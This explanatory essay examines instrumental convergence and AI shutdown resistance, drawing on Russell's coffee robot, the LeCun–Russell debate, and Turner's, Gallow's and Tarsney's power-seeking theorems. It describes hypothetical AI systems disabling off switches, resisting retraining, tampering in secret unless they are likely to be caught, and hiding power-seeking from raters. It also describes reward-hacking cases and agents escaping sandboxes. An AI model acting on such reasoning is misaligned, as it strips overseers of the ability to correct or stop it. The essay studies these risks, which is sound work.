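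### Why bonobos rarely kill

Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing among bonobos. *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees* (Weiler, 2014) reports that the primatologist Frans de Waal accepted their conclusion that chimpanzees are naturally violent, but pointed out that bonobos mingle peacefully across territorial borders, as humans do most of the time. The contrast between chimpanzees and bonobos seems to support LeCun, since nobody would attribute it to bonobos being less intelligent.

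Bonobos are not especially gentle in other ways. The study *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* compared captive groups, and the most aggressive included two bonobo groups and one chimpanzee group. Captive animals have no neighbouring communities to raid, so the study could not compare raids. *Origins of violence* finds that, across primates, species with more everyday aggression are no more likely to kill.

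Wilson and colleagues suggest that bonobos' surroundings let them stay together in larger parties, which makes it harder for attackers to catch one alone. If so, bonobos may be peaceful partly because they get few chances to kill at little risk to themselves. But this cannot be the whole explanation. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that the chimpanzees of Taï, in West Africa, seldom killed even when their communities were larger and more crowded than they are now. Many other animals also defend territories without killing. Redtail monkeys, which share a Ugandan forest with the Ngogo chimpanzees, just chase their neighbours away.

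### Appetite and calculation

Chimpanzees wait for odds of eight to one before they kill, so their attacks are not indiscriminate. They seem to judge the risk for themselves, by listening and looking before they advance, but there is no sign that they understand the benefits. Johnson and Thayer write that the raids involve no conscious planning to gain territory or offspring. Instead, males with a tendency to attack vulnerable neighbours left more descendants, and the tendency spread. Natural selection thus produced roughly the behaviour an animal would choose if it were deliberately trying to get more food for its young with as little danger as possible.

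This weakens LeCun and Zador's argument. If chimpanzees benefit from raids because the land they gain feeds their infants, an agent that can reason could see the advantage of taking land without any instinct to do so, provided it had a use for the land. Wolves, which are only distantly related to chimpanzees, also raid their neighbours. Wrangham cites a study in Denali National Park, Alaska, which estimated that other packs killed 39 to 65 per cent of adult wolves. He thinks similar ways of life, more than shared ancestry, explain why some species kill their neighbours and most do not.

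Baboons provide some evidence for LeCun's claim. Olive baboons live on rich grassland in large groups, and the females mate with many males. Hamadryas baboons live in semi-desert, where food is scarce and each female stays with one male and lets him herd her. Wrangham thinks the difference in food supply produced these habits over about 300,000 years. Yet after many generations in captivity, where keepers feed them, both kinds still form the groups they form in the wild. A reasoning agent would have changed its habits once the original reason for them disappeared, but an agent like Omohundro's chess robot would always have a reason to take more.

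### States without a common protector

Scholars of international relations have a similar dispute about states. Realists hold that states are mainly concerned with power and security, but they disagree about why. According to Johnson and Thayer, Hans Morgenthau, the leading classical realist, traced the struggle for power to an *animus dominandi*, a human desire for power, but gave no scientific account of where this desire came from.

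Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) does not rely on a drive to dominate. No authority stands above states to settle their disputes or protect them, a condition theorists call anarchy. Each state must therefore defend itself with arms and alliances, whatever its people are like. Waltz thought too much power could make a state less safe, because other states would join forces against it. John Mearsheimer, another structural realist, thinks only the most powerful state can be fully secure, so every great power would take that position if it could. He derives this from five assumptions: the system is anarchic, great powers have some ability to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, survival is the primary goal of great powers, and great powers act rationally.

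Johnson and Thayer argue that human evolution can explain the behaviour Mearsheimer describes. Humans evolved in small groups that competed for food and territory with no government above them. Selection favoured self-interest, a desire for rank and a fear of outsiders, most strongly in men. On this view, people are already inclined to compete for power and do so inside states as well, and anarchy between states only removes constraints on them. They add that the same traits can lead to cooperation and alliances.

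If Morgenthau or Johnson and Thayer are right, states seek power mainly because of human nature. An AI that did not evolve would lack that nature unless it acquired something similar in another way. Structural realism could still apply to such an AI, because none of Mearsheimer's assumptions is about evolution or a desire for power. They could hold for an AI that needed to survive to achieve its goals, could not be sure what people would do to it, and had nobody to protect it. LeCun and Zador would deny that an AI needs to care about survival, and without that assumption Mearsheimer's conclusion does not follow.

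The history of states is a poor test of these theories because evolved humans run every state. Johnson and Thayer report that warfare caused about 15 per cent of male deaths in the small-scale societies studied, compared with about 1 per cent in the United States and Europe in the twentieth century. Human nature is much the same in both groups, so circumstances must account for most of the difference. But this supports Waltz only modestly, because Johnson and Thayer also expect governments to restrain people's drives. According to Wrangham, the gap also exists because all men fight in societies without a state, while states leave most of the fighting to armies.

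Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces structural realism to evolutionary economics and, through that, to biological theories of natural selection. He argues that states can survive with many different policies. If he is right, the lack of a protector does not force every state to seek as much power as it can, and it would not force an AI to either, though competition could still select among AI systems.

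### What evolution was not trying to do

Carlsmith says in his report on power-seeking AI that some versions of the evolutionary objection ignore instrumental convergence. That thesis does not rely on the fact that humans seek power.

He also addresses the objection that most people do not seem very interested in power. He argues that their circumstances hold them back. Most people are about as capable as those around them, laws and moral scruples limit what they will do, and the effort usually isn't worth it. Few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Chimpanzees also become bolder when aggression is less risky, and they do not show a lone male the restraint they show an equal opponent.

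Carlsmith then gives a stronger form of the evolutionary objection. Natural selection often favoured power-seeking directly and nobody was trying to prevent it, whereas AI developers can try. Carlsmith suggests that if they do, it may not be very hard to train a capable system not to seek power in unintended ways. This version is compatible with instrumental convergence, because training could steer a system away from seeking power even if power would be useful to it.

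An experiment Carlsmith describes shows how an AI can learn to control resources without an evolved drive. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders still learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. But this is not evidence against the stronger objection, because the trainers were not trying to discourage such behaviour. Carlsmith thinks they probably designed the game to see whether tool use would emerge.

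Carlsmith expects developers to train strongly against any power-seeking they can observe, and perhaps against thinking about it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel suggested to him that people may rarely consider murder because they have learned not to. Carlsmith replies that murder also rarely gets people what they want, and he would expect them to consider it more often where it did. A misaligned AI would have to keep overlooking plans that would advance its goals, even though it knew enough to recognise them, and training it to do so seems to him "a delicate dance".

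Developers might also reward the wrong thing. In one case Carlsmith cites, people trained an AI to grasp an object by rating its attempts, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to hold the object. Such ratings could also teach a system to hide power-seeking from its raters.

Human evolution suggests that accurate ratings might not be enough. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but what people want is not to pass on genes but things that used to go with it, such as sex and social status, and many use birth control. Similarly, a system that behaved well throughout its training might have learned a goal other than the intended one, and would then behave differently in a new situation.

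Unlike natural selection, developers can search for situations that reveal a system's bad goals before they release it, and they may learn to identify its goals from its internal states. Carlsmith regards it as an open empirical question how often training will produce the wrong goals. He writes that it "would be great news for existential safety" if it proves easy to build capable systems that do not seek power even when their other goals are flawed.

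## The coffee-fetching robot: self-protection without a survival instinct

In September 2019, LeCun shared the article he had written with Zador on Facebook. A commenter named Elliot Olds complained that it ignored the argument that worried people most. He wrote that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with that goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, joined the discussion and offered a simpler example.

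*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a transcript of the thread, records Russell's example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the robot will "necessarily" press the button, although it has no hatred, no desire for power and no survival instinct. He called this a simple mathematical observation.

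### What the robot gains by disabling its switch

Russell described his example as a toy MDP, or Markov decision process, the usual mathematical form for a reinforcement learning problem. An MDP specifies the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the reward at each step. The probabilities depend only on the current situation and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there. A solution is a rule that picks an action for every situation, and the optimal solution has the highest expected total reward.

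Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and someone will switch it off first with probability p. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 1 − p. Disabling the switch lowers its score by c and carries a risk r that people will retaliate and the robot will fail anyway, so its expected score is 1 − r − c. Disabling the switch therefore gives the robot a higher expected score roughly when p is greater than r + c.

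In Russell's version, nobody retaliates and disabling the switch uses no resources, so r and c are both zero and any chance of being switched off gives the robot a reason to disable it. But if p is 0.01 and r + c is 0.05, the robot does better to leave the switch alone, which has an expected value of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for disabling it.

Longer tasks change the result again. Suppose the task takes 100 days, the reward comes only at the end, and there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone switches the robot off. Its chance of lasting all 100 days is 0.99^100, so its expected score is about 0.37. If it can disable the switch on the first day, with the same one-off deduction of 0.05 for effort and risk, its expected score rises to 0.95. With these figures, disabling the switch gives a higher expected score for any task of six days or more.

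Russell is right, then, that a task alone can supply a motive for self-protection, but the strength of that motive depends on the numbers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly concedes that a shutdown before the deadline lowers the agent's success by definition, but calls this only "an incentive, not a prediction" without magnitudes.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) presents a similar problem as a simple computer game. An agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. On the way it must cross a tile where, half the time, an interruption freezes it until the game ends at step 100. It can prevent this by first stepping on a button off its path. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted,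 while the route through the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An agent that ignores the button averages −29, because it loses 100 points whenever it is interrupted.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning programs on this game with the same rewards. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it. A2C learns from the scores its behaviour actually earns, including scores lowered by interruptions. Rainbow estimates the value of each move separately, and the researchers had set it up to attribute the lost points to the move the interruption forced on it, not the move it had chosen. A particular training method therefore does not always produce the behaviour that is optimal in an MDP.

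A model can also behave well in such a game by accident. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version to four language models. One moved straight onto the interruption tile, but only because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

### Doing without the instinct

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the coffee robot to answer people who expect AI to be harmless because it lacks greedy evolved drives. Their answer, *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, appears on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their robot has to cross a street to get the coffee, and it avoids rolling in front of a truck because a smashed robot can't fetch anything. They argue that survival instincts are one way of doing the work of staying alive, and that an AI would have to do the same work in some other way. In their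 view, the danger comes "from the work, not from the reason the work is done".

This is a good answer to LeCun and Zador's article, but the truck is an easy case. Waiting for it to pass takes a few seconds and provokes nobody, so r + c is almost zero. It could be much larger for a robot that tries to stop people from using its off switch.

The reason for the work also matters more than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. Unlike an evolved drive, the robot's motive depends on p, r and c, and people can change all three.

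In the Facebook thread, LeCun argued that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than hard-wired ones, and again cited the orangutan. The worked example doesn't support any general ranking of the two. The robot would lose 0.04 by disabling its switch if the task took one day, but would gain 0.58, more than half the value of the coffee, if it took 100 days.

### Once the coffee has arrived

LeCun first replied to Russell that the robot's motive to protect itself ends with the task, so you can turn it off after it has brought the coffee. On these numbers, he is right about short errands. Even on the 100-day task, the motive weakens towards the end. With five days left, the chance of a switch-off is just under 0.05, so a robot that had not yet disabled its switch would no longer gain by doing so. But a robot that planned ahead would have disabled it on the first day.

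Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the motive would end even then. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* they imagine an AI that cares only about painting one car red. Like Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips, it could keep using resources to make sure it had succeeded, and also to build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue. An AI with many goals would still have the motive if there were even one goal it could never fully satisfy.

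How much this matters depends on how much effort and risk resistance involves. A robot that is 99.9 per cent sure it has delivered the coffee has at most a thousandth of its goal's value left to gain, so it has no reason to fight anyone unless it expects to lose less than that by fighting. LeCun's reply is convincing for a machine about as capable as the people around it, but less so for one that could resist with almost no effort or risk.

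LeCun's later plans also make the reply harder for him to use, because the machine they describe would never finish its task. The post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his design for a machine that would try to minimise a built-in cost over the long run, with hard-wired drives that might include one for a full energy supply.

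### Safeguard terms

LeCun put more weight on another reply. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to provide a way to add more later. He compared Russell's example to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people.

In the worked example, a safeguard could be a penalty for disabling the switch. A penalty of 0.6 would deter even the 100-day robot, and a penalty of 1, the whole value of the coffee, would deter the robot however long the task lasted. LeCun is right that adding a simple term to the robot's objective solves the problem as Russell stated it.

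Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right. A robot with a penalty for touching its switch might lock the door to the room, or talk the person out of using the switch. LeCun has since proposed broader rules: according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he wants designers to hard-wire empathy and submission to humans, along with many simpler guardrails. These rules would cover more cases than a ban on touching a switch, but empathy and submission are much harder to specify.

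The blog post *Fetch The Coffee!* (2019) makes a better argument for LeCun's position than he did. A servant that can carry out requests in general must work out for itself that "fetch the coffee" means a drinkable amount, soon, and by a reasonable route. With the same understanding, it might conclude that killing someone on the way would make the errand a failure. It may therefore be difficult to build a generally intelligent servant that doesn't acquire some safeguards in the process. In reply, one commenter described a robot that people train by rating its deliveries. The robot would learn not to spill the coffee, but it might learn nothing about killing people if doing so had never been a quicker way to deliver the coffee during training. The two sides disagree about how training carries over to new situations, a question that Russell's example leaves out.

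Russell's own remedy is to make the robot unsure of its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) describes a robot that tries to serve a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. Suppose the robot assigns its plan a 90 per cent chance of being worth 1 to her and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −2. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7. If it shows her the plan and waits, she will stop the plan only when it is bad, so the expected value rises to 0.9 and the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working.

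The coffee robot has no such reason, because in Russell's example the chance that the robot is switched off doesn't depend on whether fetching the coffee is a good idea. A person reaching for the switch therefore gives the robot no evidence that fetching it is a mistake.

This remedy depends on people using the switch sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what people want and knows them to be irrational. An AI that was confident and thought little of human judgement would, much like the car, have little reason to let people switch it off.

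### Goals with conditions attached

The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects the idea that machines will have the kind of goals that lead to self-protection. The title of his 2026 essay, *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, refers to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts to avoid disconnection. He argues that evolution gave animals goals that persist from one context to the next, and that people wrongly expect the same of AI. He makes an exception for AI systems that reproduce under blind natural selection.

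Boudry says that all other systems should pursue their goals only while they are running, and always subject to further instructions. Designers might add a clause that sets a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

In the coffee example, a time limit of five days works well because the robot then has nothing to gain by disabling its switch. The zero-reward clause also works if the robot can't get round it. But if the score depends on someone noticing the resistance, the 100-day robot would still gain by tampering in secret unless it expected at least a 60 per cent chance of being caught.

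The effect of "only while you are running" is harder to say, because the robot also needs a score for being switched off. If that score is zero, the original problem returns. If it is higher than the robot could expect from carrying on, the robot has a reason to switch itself off. Leike and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, where the incentive to interfere vanishes only when the two values are exactly equal.

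*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) gives Boudry some support. Thorstad examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, under which an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Among other things, the theorem assumes that the agent cares only about results and is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button. A non-resistance clause would remove that indifference. Thorstad also notes that an agent can have several goals, and that respect for human preferences might outweigh self-protection. He compares a conditional preference to that of his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it on request.

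So an intelligent agent could have the sort of goals Boudry describes. But most of his argument is about how people *should* design AI, where Russell would agree with him, and it doesn't establish that training will produce those goals. Thorstad, who is sceptical of the shutdown argument, finds that the technical solutions proposed so far greatly reduce a system's performance, which would give companies a reason not to use them.

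Boudry points out that no existing chess engine resists being unplugged when it is about to win. But a chess engine can only make chess moves, and its model of the world doesn't include a plug. Omohundro's chess robot has the same goal, but its model of the world includes its off switch, and it can act on that information.

In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, programmed targets of machines. This does not answer Russell's argument, because the coffee robot has only a narrow, programmed target and no sense of self, yet on a long enough task, disabling its off switch would still help it reach that target. One of Boudry's readers replied that AI agents already pursue goals, and over longer and longer periods. In the worked example, the longer period is what makes disabling the switch worthwhile.

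### Retaliation and guardian machines

In the Facebook thread, Zador objected that Russell had simply asserted that switching off the human was the best solution. People might retaliate unless the robot was omnipotent. Russell answered that this was like denying that 2 + 2 equals 4 because the sum would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He was right about his example, which he had defined without retaliation. But people do retaliate outside toy examples, and the assumption Zador identified, that they won't, is the one that matters most in those cases.

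His objection is even stronger if the risk continues after the first day. Suppose disabling the switch exposes the robot to a 5 per cent chance of retaliation every day. Its chance of lasting 100 days is then less than 1 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if it leaves the switch alone.

The risk of retaliation gives a robot a stronger reason to avoid killing people than to accept shutdown. A robot protecting its task would look for the method with the least effort and risk, and many methods would provoke less anger than killing. Zador himself suggested that an omnipotent robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could ever switch off was also something to avoid.

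Zador and LeCun both suggested building other machines to guard against dangerous ones. LeCun claimed that a machine designed solely to neutralise an evil super-intelligent one would "win every time" if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. If he is right, r is close to 1 for any resistance that the guardian detects, which is more than enough to deter the 100-day robot, since a one-off risk of about 0.6 would do so.

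But the same reasoning applies to the guardian. Its task has no end date, and it cannot protect anyone while it is switched off, so it would have a stronger motive than the coffee robot to disable its own off switch. Russell called the proposal terrifying and said the American gun lobby would approve. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, took Russell to mean that the guardians would have weapons and might be misaligned themselves. LeCun replied that the guardians would be like police with authority only over AI systems. But that limit is itself a safeguard term that the guardian's designers would have to get right.

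### Facebook's objectives

Russell rejected the claim that only stupid people would build in a bad objective, saying that designers do so "all the time". LeCun himself supplied the best-known example, Facebook, where he worked. He wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that connected with billions of people for hours every day. LeCun thought the story unremarkable because the company had acted to correct the bad side effects once they appeared.

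Each of them was partly right. Competent designers had made the kind of mistake that LeCun attributed to stupidity, and had then corrected it. But the software could not stop them from correcting it. LeCun made this point when he wrote that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, and that systems trained in advance could not depart from what they had learned.

That is no longer true. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun told her that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the leaky sandboxes, the isolated computing environments that should have contained them, and considers such incidents entirely preventable. He describes the agents much as Russell describes the coffee robot, which does harm by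 doing what it was asked. The incident is not evidence of self-protection, and LeCun may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented it.

Bengio thought the main disagreement in the 2019 debate was over whether people could handle the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1 per cent risk. Bengio also worried that one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous AI even if everyone else took precautions, but he thought then that people would probably learn to handle the problem. By October 2026, according to Forlini, LeCun was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who was not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

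LeCun ended by suggesting that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective, so people must be able to change it, and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. But the coffee example also applies to changing the objective. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has the same reason to prevent someone from reprogramming it to fetch tea as it has to prevent a shutdown, because no coffee will arrive in either case.

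## Theorems on power-seeking: how far the coffee argument generalises

Instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals, so Russell's coffee robot, a single example with a goal chosen to suit his argument, cannot establish it. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Oregon State University, was still trying to prove a general version when Russell and LeCun argued on Facebook in September 2019. He later wrote that the debaters were confused because none of them realised what they should be estimating. He thought they needed to specify the environment an AI acts in and their beliefs about what its objective might be, then ask how probable it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that the AI would learn to seek it.

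### One outcome against several

Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown, which leads to one outcome, and staying on, which lets it pick between two others. We have no idea what it wants, so we give each of the three outcomes a random value, independently and from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is the better choice only if its outcome is the best of the three, so staying on is better with probability 2/3. If staying on gives the agent a choice of 99 outcomes, the probability rises to 99/100.

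This calculation assumes that the agent knows where each choice leads, can reach any of the outcomes for certain and always takes the best one. It also assumes that staying on uses up nothing the agent values, and that the agent cares only about the final outcome. Because the values are independent, two outcomes that look almost the same to us can have completely different values for the agent.

The counting also works without random draws. Any three different values, such as 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the three outcomes in six orders. Shutdown gets the highest value in two of them. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on, which is again two thirds.

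### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count in this second way. They hold the environment, an MDP, fixed and swap the rewards between its states in every possible way. They say that an action tends to be optimal for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function you start from, at least as many of the swapped versions favour that action as favour the alternative. This is a little weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because a tie also qualifies.

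One of Turner and colleagues' results holds however much the agent discounts the future. Suppose one action opens up a set of futures that contains a relabelled copy of everything another action opens up, and the agent can't reach those futures in any other way. The action with the larger set then tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe this requirement as hard to satisfy, and real environments seldom contain such exact copies.

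Their main theorem needs less symmetry but applies only to an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. That average depends only on where the agent eventually settles. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent tends not to settle in a given state when it could settle in others. An MDP often represents shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

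In their Pac-Man example, the player will be killed by a ghost if it goes left, while thousands of long-run patterns remain open in the other directions. Most reward functions therefore favour another direction, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

The agent's patience matters a lot here. If it cares only about the reward at the next step, and each action leads to one new state, each of the two actions is equally likely to be the better one, no matter how many options lie beyond them. The length of the task had a similar effect on the coffee robot.

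Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from there. If the value of each state is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose either of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. An action that leads to more power is usually optimal for most goals, but not always. In one small environment, a route to a state with a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. For the rest it is a detour, and the best route leads to a state with a power of 2/3.

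The theorems cover agents that act optimally in finite environments they can observe completely. Trained systems rarely act optimally. Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

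*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the approach to agents that are not optimal, including some that learn from experience. Its argument depends on being able to redirect an agent's decisions toward different outcomes by changing its objective. This answers the objection that no real system is optimal, but it does not show that the objectives of real systems resemble a random selection from all possible ones.

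### How many outcomes count as shutdown

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns the option-counting argument around by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave, and each state is an internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. With 1,000 states in Dreamland and 99 outcomes outside it, the arithmetic of the earlier example gives a probability of 1000/1099, or about 91 per cent.

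If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a clever agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, and value them alike, then the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter. But then it is hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

Nobody is likely to take Dreamland seriously as a safety measure, so defenders of the theorem have to explain why it wouldn't work on an agent. They can say that people build AI to change things in the outside world, and that for most such goals, a thousand ways of counting sheep are the same outcome. This answer seems reasonable, but it assumes something about what AI systems will want, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to avoid such assumptions.

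### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow starts from a similar ignorance about goals but reaches weaker conclusions. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and represents those desires by assigning a number to every way the world could turn out. Each outcome's number has the same average and is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. Knowing some of the numbers doesn't help us predict the rest.

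For a single decision with no further choices to follow, he proves that Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, as long as their expected consequences differ. This holds even if one act is exterminating humanity and the other is dancing the Macarena. The result is consistent with the probability of 2/3 for staying on, because the agent in that example chooses again after deciding to stay on, and the second choice creates the advantage.

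Gallow finds the same advantage when Sia makes a series of decisions. In one example, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and see tomorrow's. She will very probably wait on the first day, because today's prize is worth taking only if it is better than every later one. So he does find a bias towards choices that allow more choices later on.

He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. Keeping her desires leaves her two outcomes to choose from instead of one, so under the assumptions of the earlier example she keeps them with probability 2/3. Here Gallow agrees with Bostrom, whose list includes preserving final goals.

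Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. They may be right about what counts as irrational. But Gallow's calculation requires only that an agent can foresee, while it still has the goal, that changing it would make success less likely.

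The last bias Gallow identifies is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with many possible results is an average over all of them, which pulls it towards the middle. An act with one certain result is therefore more likely to be the best on offer, and also more likely to be the worst. This bias may work against one item on Bostrom's list, making oneself more intelligent, since Sia can't easily predict what she would do afterwards.

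Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, technology, intelligence or resources. To show that wanting options is different from wanting to survive, he offers Sia a choice between a safe act, which ends the game with her alive, and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, a Sia with randomly chosen desires is more likely to play than to take the safe act, even though she has a one in six chance of dying.

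The roulette example is rather artificial, since survival normally brings more choices and in this example the safe act brings none. For an AI facing an off switch, staying on and keeping options open usually go together. Gallow accepts that the two may overlap in particular decisions, but he also argues that a real agent can care about how it reaches an outcome. If Sia loves calculating the digits of pi, she may not want to interrupt her calculations to turn humanity into computers, even if doing so would give her more digits in the end.

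*The Veto Variable* replies to Gallow that an early shutdown is a setback by definition, which requires no assumption about how goals are distributed. That is true, and it restores the coffee robot's motive for every goal that takes time to achieve. But Gallow was asking what an agent would do given all its desires, and a setback to one of them does not determine that.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, so they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. Even if Sia is somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she may still be very unlikely to do either.

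One of his own results is less comforting. With three acts available, a random Sia has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any given one, including a catastrophic one. This guaranteed minimum halves with each extra act, falling to about 0.2 per cent with ten. But when the danger is this large, the probability of power-seeking matters as well as any bias towards it. As Tarsney remarks, a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

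### Ranking positions by power

Gallow jokes that power is useful in the same trivial sense as free birthday candles, which leave nobody worse off. Tarsney thinks there is more to say. He treats an agent's power as the range of results it could bring about. A result may be a guaranteed outcome or a set of probabilities for different outcomes. More power means a wider range, but "wider" can be defined in several ways.

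Tarsney then asks what an agent with random goals would do when it must choose between two positions, A and B. Besides impartiality between outcomes, he assumes that no goal is ruled out in advance and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The answer depends on how A's range exceeds B's:

| How A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers everything B offers, and more | It is more likely to choose A |
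| A extends B's range in every direction, so it offers something better whatever the goal | It chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers everything B would offer if we relabelled the outcomes, and more | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| A extends B's relabelled range in every direction | It is more likely to choose A |

Money, energy and computing power might expand an agent's options in every direction, because they help with almost anything. Survival fits the first row, since an agent that is still running could do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. Tarsney says this requires some idealisation. Gallow would object here, because an agent might care whether it is idle or destroyed.

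These results also bear on the birthday candles. If A is better than B for an agent, the agent will accept some risk or sacrifice to get A. If A is better whatever an agent cares about, then any agent that cares about anything will accept a small enough risk or sacrifice to get it. So the usefulness of power affects behaviour, although we cannot tell from these results how much risk an agent would accept.

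But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/4.

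An easy-to-please agent, which would be happy with nine of the ten outcomes, does best by ruling out the bad one. It is then certain to be happy, whereas boosting an outcome it likes would give it 11 chances in 12. A hard-to-please agent, which wants just one of the ten, does better by boosting that outcome, which gives it 1 chance in 4 instead of the 1 in 9 it gets by ruling out another. We therefore can't rank the two positions by power in a way that predicts an agent's choice without knowing what kind of agent it is.

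Both agents, however, would want the power to bring about any outcome they liked with certainty, because each would then get exactly what it wanted. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and seeking power is risky, it may be little help in predicting what an agent will do.

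No conqueror in history had absolute power within reach, and neither did Truman, even when only the United States had atomic weapons. The restraint of past powers and the aggression of past conquerors are therefore both weak evidence about an AI that could control nearly everything, if such an AI is possible.

### From useful power to conquest

Thorstad separates three claims that people often combine under the name of instrumental convergence. Goal realisation is the claim that some things, such as money or power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

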